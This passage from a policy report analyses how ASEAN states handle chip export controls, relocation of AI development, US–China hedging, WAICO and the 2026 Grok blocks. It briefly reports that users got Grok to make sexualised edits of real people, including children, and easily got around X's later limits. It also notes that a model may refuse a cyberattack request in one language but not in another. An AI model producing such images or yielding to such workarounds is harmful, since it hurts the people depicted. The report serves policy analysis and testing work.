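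The reply is that these countries have their own interest in preventing evasion. They buy their best chips from American companies, and BIS has threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" with consequences including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. If one careless data center operator led Washington to refuse licenses for all of Malaysia, hospitals and universities with no Chinese customers would also lose access to American chips.

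Singapore accepted much of this reasoning before the new rule existed. In February 2025, a minister told parliament that the government would act under Singapore's laws against companies that dishonestly evaded export controls, and that it was in the "national interest to secure access to leading-edge technology". Once in force, Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement with the United States would also commit Malaysia to cooperating with those controls.

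Fraud prosecutions work well against smuggling because someone usually has to lie to a supplier, but they are of little use when a customer rents computing power from a data center without deceiving anyone. To police such rentals, Malaysia would need to require data centers to identify their largest customers. It could do this under its own law and for its own reasons, since it allocates scarce land and electricity to data centers and has good cause to know who is using them. A register of these customers would also help Malaysia defend honest companies against vague American suspicions.

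### Has anyone moved to escape AI safety rules?

There is no documented case of a developer choosing Southeast Asia because its AI safety rules were lighter. This does not prove that it has never happened, since companies have little reason to publicize such a motive. But it is some evidence, because Chinese companies did not publicize their Malaysian rentals either, and reporters still found several of them.

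The best-known company to relocate is Manus, an AI agent start-up that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and to access to foreign technology and customers, rather than to AI safety rules.

A developer would also gain little by moving to Southeast Asia, because most existing AI safety rules depend on where it offers its product. The European Union's AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, including those trained in Johor. A Beijing company that trains a model in Malaysia still has to pass China's content tests before it launches a chatbot at home. The tests don't apply to models that it never releases to the public, so it doesn't need to leave China to do research on them. Differences among Southeast Asia's national AI laws matter mainly to companies that serve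 customers there.

Ordinary business reasons explain most of the data center boom. According to Wen, American and Chinese technology companies want land, electricity and a presence in the region's growing digital markets. Malaysia offers tax allowances for data center investment, and parts of Batam are special economic zones with their own tax breaks. Chinese companies also wanted to use American chips that they could not import into China.

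One domestic regulation did push data centers across a border, but it concerned land and energy. Singapore stopped approving most new data centers in 2019 because they used so much of both, and resumed approvals only gradually from 2022. Nearby Johor and Batam could offer the land and energy that Singapore was rationing. Companies will clearly move large computing projects to avoid a strict rule when there is an alternative close by.

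Safety rules could have a similar effect if they depended on where a model is trained. Suppose a country required an independent test before any very large training run on its territory. A developer could send its data to Johor, train the model there and bring back the result, much as the Chinese engineers planned to do. Models don't have to be trained near their users, so the move would require little beyond rent and time. A rule covering every model a developer sells or uses in the country, wherever it was trained, would remove most of the incentive to move.

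Renting chips to foreign developers already creates a safety problem, even if none of them came to avoid safety rules. BIS worries that rented chips could help train models for cyberattacks or weapons development. The Malaysian government does not know who many of these developers are, and no law in force lets it test what they build. A developer could train a dangerous model in Johor and take it out of the country on a hard drive before any Malaysian official knew it existed.

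## Has hedging won ASEAN states influence over safety norms?

No ASEAN state has clearly used its ties with both the United States and China to change an AI safety norm. Good relations with both powers have helped Singapore bring American and Chinese researchers together, and seven ASEAN members have signed a treaty that could give them votes in WAICO. But the region's clearest success with a foreign developer came in January 2026, when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok without needing a Chinese alternative.

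### A bargaining model

In principle, a second supplier should help a state bargain with the first. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how.

Suppose a state values the American package of chips, cloud services and models at 10 and the Chinese package at 7. Having both is worth 14 rather than 17, because they partly overlap. Washington wants concessions in return for its package, such as enforcing American export controls or dropping a law that American companies dislike. The state agrees only if it loses no more from the concessions than it gains from the package.

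| Situation | Value without the American package | Value with it | Most the state would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese offer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The state may hold both | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| The state must choose | 7 | 10 | 3 |

If the talks fail, a state with no Chinese offer gets nothing, so it would concede up to 10 for the American package. A state with a Chinese offer would still have 7. For that state, the American package adds 7 if it may hold both, but only 3 if it has to give up the Chinese package.

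A Chinese offer limits what Washington can demand of an ASEAN state, even if the state never accepts it. If the state is allowed to use both American and Chinese technology, its protection depends on how well one can replace the other. Chinese models can replace American ones for many purposes, but Chinese chips are a poorer substitute, so states should find it easier to resist American demands over models than over chips.

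Exclusivity leaves less for the state and Washington to share. If they split the state's gain evenly, a state that may use both ecosystems concedes 3.5 and ends up with 10.5, while one that must choose concedes 1.5 and ends up with 8.5. Washington gets 2 less in concessions under exclusivity, so it should insist on it only if keeping China out is worth more than that.

The same numbers may explain why Beijing has not asked for exclusivity. A state that already has the American package gains 4 by adding the Chinese one, so Beijing can ask for something in return. If Beijing made the state choose, it would choose the American package.

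If Beijing keeps its best models at home, the value of the Chinese package falls to 4 and the value of both packages together falls to 12. The state would then concede up to 8 to keep both. If it had to choose one, it would concede up to 6, twice as much as before. A hedging state's bargaining power therefore depends partly on Beijing's export decisions, which the state does not control.

Threats can weaken the state further. If Washington imposes a tariff that costs the state 5 whenever it refuses a deal, refusing leaves it with 2 instead of 7. It would then concede up to 12 to hold both packages, more than it would have conceded with no Chinese offer and no tariff. Indonesia and Vietnam faced this kind of pressure in 2025, when their dependence on the American market led them to accommodate Washington's demands.

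### What have governments bargained for?

In the model, the state only limits what Washington can take from it. To change a safety norm, it would have to ask for something, such as an independent test before an AI system's release, and use bargaining power that it could have used to get something else.

Most ASEAN governments have used hedging to pursue economic goals rather than influence over safety norms. Indonesia and Malaysia negotiated with Washington over tariffs. Malaysia also wants advanced chips without turning away Chinese companies, and the Philippines wants factories in New Clark City. Indonesia's stated reasons for joining WAICO were mainly economic too. Its coordinating minister, Airlangga Hartarto, told ANTARA that President Prabowo Subianto had ordered the signing to promote economic development and improve people's well-being.

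These priorities are reasonable. A lower tariff helps a country's own exporters within months, and its government can take the credit. The benefits of a safer model are shared by users everywhere, including in countries that gave up nothing to get it, so each government has a reason to let another one make the concessions.

Singapore has shown more interest in rules. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that differing AI standards would make business harder for local companies, according to the Taiwanese news report *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (商傳媒, 2026). Wong and colleagues argue that Singapore has used its shortage of land and energy to gain influence over data center standards, since companies that want to build there must accept its terms. But those standards mostly concern sustainability.

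Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic cover the safety of advanced models, but there is no sign that Singapore obtained them by threatening to turn to Chinese suppliers.

### The Grok restrictions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available on his social network, X. By early January 2026, users were getting it to edit photos of real people, including children, to make them look naked or nearly naked.

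Malaysia's communications regulator sent X notices on 3 and 8 January requiring technical controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* reports that the regulator found X's two replies insufficient. X relied mainly on users to report bad images, while the regulator wanted it to address risks in the system's design. The regulator was demanding a safety norm under which developers should prevent foreseeable harm before users complain.

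Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, describes Indonesia's block on 10 January as the first by any state. Others quickly followed:

| Date in 2026 | In Southeast Asia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks it | |
| 12 January | | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | | California announces an investigation; X announces new limits on Grok |
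| 15–16 January | The Philippines announces a block and imposes it | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block | |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | | The European Union opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia begins restoring access, with conditions | |

On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to DW, X said the measures applied to all users, including paying ones. But Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) described the restriction as applying in places where such images are illegal. The company may therefore have changed less in countries without such laws. TechSpot cited reports that users could easily get around the new limits.

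#### Did the blocks cause the change?

X announced the new limits before the Philippines blocked Grok and 12 days before the European Commission announced its investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), so neither action prompted the limits, though X may have anticipated both. The other possible causes are the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, the British and Californian investigations and a worldwide public outcry, but outsiders cannot separate their effects because they all came within the same few days.

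Britain and California probably had more leverage over the company. British law lets Ofcom fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and xAI had its headquarters in California. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's measures but kept its investigation open. A temporary block in Indonesia or Malaysia would have embarrassed X and lost it some users, but it would have posed less legal danger.

The Southeast Asian blocks had a clearer effect on what X and xAI promised each country. xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to an AFP story in The News. Malaysia lifted its restriction after a meeting with X on 21 January. SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026) reports that the regulator first confirmed that X had added safeguards.

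Indonesia kept Grok suspended the longest and received a written commitment from X Corp. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that the company promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and incident response procedures. ANTARA reported that access remained conditional, and officials said they could suspend Grok again.

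These promises are fairly good evidence of influence, because governments made specific demands and a developer that had resisted them gave way. It is harder to judge how well the safeguards worked. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that the Philippines lifted its block after only five days, when an official said the government had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied.

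#### Did hedging help?

The three governments could block Grok without depriving their citizens of chatbots, because plenty of others were available. Many of those were American, including ChatGPT and Gemini, so a country with no Chinese suppliers could have done the same. Britain, a close American ally, was also willing to confront Grok's maker.

Experience in restricting websites mattered more than hedging. Trajano notes that all three governments had already done this over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the legal powers and technical means to act quickly. Malaysia, for example, used a 1998 communications law.

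The same method would be much harder to use against a supplier that a country needs. Blocking Grok inconveniences some of its users, but refusing Nvidia chips would leave data centers half empty. Officials could also see the harm from Grok by looking at the images, but they would need specialists and good access to a model to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The Singapore Consensus

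On 26 April 2025, Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In May, they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The document sorts safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. The participants also looked for work that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. Competing aircraft makers do this when they exchange safety information.

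Singapore's relations with both powers helped it host the meeting. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organize it, said Singapore was one of the few countries to get along well with both East and West. But the meeting could have been held elsewhere. American and Chinese scientists had been meeting since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including in Beijing and Venice.

The consensus has had little visible effect on what governments or companies do. It sets research priorities but imposes no duties. No developer is known to have delayed a model because of it, and no government is known to have adopted a test because of it. Singapore's joint tests with other safety institutes cover some of the same subjects, but they began in 2024, before the meeting.

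The consensus may still have influenced which projects researchers chose, an effect that would be hard to trace. But it did not keep AI safety on Washington's diplomatic agenda, as the AI Opportunity Statement showed a year later.

### What did WAICO's ASEAN founders obtain?

The five ASEAN states among WAICO's founding signatories had a better chance than later signatories to influence the text of its agreement. According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO's aims include safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with customers, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development.

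None of these aims or functions is specific to Southeast Asia, and no known public record shows who proposed which clause. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to an initiative that China announced in 2023. That initiative already included respect for national sovereignty and the idea of AI as a global public good. If the ASEAN founders added anything on safety, they have not publicized it.

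CEIAS argues that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them. This would suit Laos or Cambodia, which want training and technology. But a country that gains AI systems but cannot test them could face more risk.

The seven ASEAN signatories would each gain a vote in WAICO if they joined, because every member sits on its Council. The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, 13 could block a proposal, so the ASEAN states would need six allies to do so. China would have no formal veto, although it hosts the headquarters and may supply much of the money and expertise.

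These rules give ASEAN states more formal power than they have in Pax Silica, which has no treaty or voting system. But votes matter only if the Council decides something important, and WAICO could spend years organizing training courses without ever voting on how to test a model.

#### Ratification as a bargaining chip

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers approved it on 6 November. Magliveras worries that the low threshold could leave WAICO with very few members at first. A small membership could help an ASEAN state that ratifies early, because the Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial rules.

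Indonesia or Malaysia could, for example, offer to ratify if China supported a working group on testing models in Southeast Asian languages. The Council can create such groups under the agreement. China wants members and could easily grant this request, so the offer would be a good test of whether China's courtship gives ASEAN states influence over safety. Neither government is known to have made such an offer.

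Singapore could also follow WAICO's work on standards without joining, because the Council can admit non-members as observers, though Washington might still object. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore quoted by 商傳媒, thinks full membership could give Singapore a greater say over AI governance standards, provided WAICO does real work and operates independently. Neither condition is certain while China is the only country that has ratified the agreement.

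### ASEAN states in the United Nations talks

The United Nations offers ASEAN states a place to influence AI norms without joining either power's group. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He Ruimin, a senior Singaporean AI official, had served on the advisory body that recommended both. Its members served as individuals, so his role is better evidence of Singaporean expertise than of ASEAN's influence.

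Singapore's ideas also reach a much larger audience through its digital program for the Forum of Small States than through ASEAN. But no joint ASEAN proposal is known to have changed the UN panel's work or the outcome of the first dialogue, in July 2026.

Even a successful proposal would have limited force. Magliveras notes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding AI rules and that governments are not discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI. He suggests that WAICO's work could eventually influence the UN's. ASEAN's signatories would then have two chances to promote the same idea, though they have not yet publicly agreed on one.

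### Swing countries or architects of norms?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Beijing's need to court partners gives power to "swing countries", which have not committed to either side, AsiaOne reports. Indonesia fits this description well: it has minerals and a large population, and it wants to belong to both groups.

The argument explains why the powers court Indonesia, but it does not show that Indonesia can change how they test or release AI. To influence them, a swing country has to want something specific and be able to withhold something if they refuse. It also loses bargaining power if it can no longer change sides. If Washington enforced the exclusivity in its draft letter of August 2026, a country that chose Pax Silica could no longer use WAICO membership to bargain.

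In *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* (2025), Aleksei Turobov makes the stronger claim that ASEAN has come to shape rules by working with all the powers and offering them neutral ground. He sees this as more ambitious than hedging. He studied 85 ASEAN policy documents and communiqués from 2017 to 2024 and found no language about an AI arms race or technological supremacy.

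The documents are good evidence of how ASEAN presents itself but weak evidence of influence, because an organization can write about cooperation for years without changing anyone else's behavior. To show influence, Turobov would need to find an idea that started in ASEAN and then appeared in an American or Chinese policy. His chronology also fits the argument poorly, since he found almost nothing formal on AI ethics in ASEAN's documents before 2023. He regards this as patience, but the delay also gave other governments several years to write the principles first.

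ASEAN states have done much of the copying themselves. ASEAN's guides rely heavily on Singapore's frameworks, and Vietnam and Thailand have borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. Singapore's influence on its neighbors is an achievement for a small state, but it came from writing usable guidance early and would not have required playing the United States against China.

ASEAN's lack of a frontier developer is a more serious obstacle. A government can order a domestic developer to test a model before release, but ASEAN governments can mostly only set conditions on how foreign models are used. They also have no frontier models of their own to restrict in exchange for American or Chinese restraint. The region's chip plants and data centers give them other leverage. Malaysia, for example, could require foreign developers that train large models in Johor to disclose their safety tests, though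 some might then rent computing capacity elsewhere.

Southeast Asia as a whole is a large market for OpenAI and Alibaba, though Laos alone matters little to them. Governments in the region can use that size to influence safety norms only if several of them make the same demand. ASEAN has not agreed on one, and Singapore's government told parliament in September that ASEAN has no position on WAICO or Pax Silica.

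### Could ASEAN states bargain together?

Carnegie China recommends a "united front" on technology, with common standards and shared regulatory staff, and expects this to earn ASEAN more respect from China. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* proposes "collaborative hedging", in which governments align their policies with one another and avoid aligning with either power.

Joint bargaining suits demands for safety because many safeguards cost about the same to build for one country as for ten. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $3 million, and access to each ASEAN market is worth $1 million. If one government demanded the safeguard, the developer would leave that market. If five demanded it together, the developer would lose $5 million by refusing and only $3 million by agreeing.

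The developer could still break up the coalition. If it persuaded three of the five governments to drop the demand, perhaps by promising each a data center, the other two markets would be worth too little to justify the safeguard. This is a realistic danger because Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam often compete for the same investment. American tariffs could also divide the coalition, since each government negotiates its own rate.

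ASEAN decides by consensus, so all eleven members are unlikely to make a joint demand, but a smaller group could. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have more than half of ASEAN's population, and all three blocked Grok within a week. They accepted separate promises on different dates. Next time they could agree on common conditions beforehand and restore access together, so that a developer could not settle with one country on weaker terms and use that deal to press the others.

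Trajano proposes regional principles on sexual deepfakes and child protection, backed by risk assessments, safer design, quick removal of harmful content and talks with regulators before a product launches. Starting with child protection makes sense because governments with very different politics already agree on it, and Washington would find it awkward to call such rules protectionist. An agreement on dangerous cyber or biological capabilities would be harder because it would need technical evidence that most of these governments cannot produce alone.

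### A shared regional laboratory

Fulcrum also discusses an "Airbus for ASEAN AI", an idea from Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan. Airbus began as a consortium in which European countries combined their aircraft industries to compete with larger American companies. In the AI version, national laboratories and companies would jointly build products and offer them somewhat like a public utility. Taylor and Tan argue that separate national projects cannot match American or Chinese computing power, talent and data.

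A regional developer could give ASEAN more influence because it would have its own model to test, restrict or share. But ASEAN has no frontier AI companies to combine, whereas Airbus's founders already had strong aircraft industries. Its members would have to agree on who would pay, where to put the computers and whose engineers would lead. The developer would probably also need Nvidia chips, so Washington could slow or stop it by refusing export licenses.

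A shared testing laboratory would be much cheaper. It could start with open-weight models such as Qwen and ask American companies for private access to theirs. Its staff could check whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English also refuses in Thai or Burmese. Singapore could supply experienced testers, and other members language experts and examples of local scams.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network could run such a laboratory. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes plans for joint research with foreign governments, companies and universities. These partners could provide money and models, but the laboratory would need the right to publish its results without their approval. It would also need protection from ASEAN members, since a government negotiating for a data center might not want the laboratory to publish a bad result about the company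 planning to build it.
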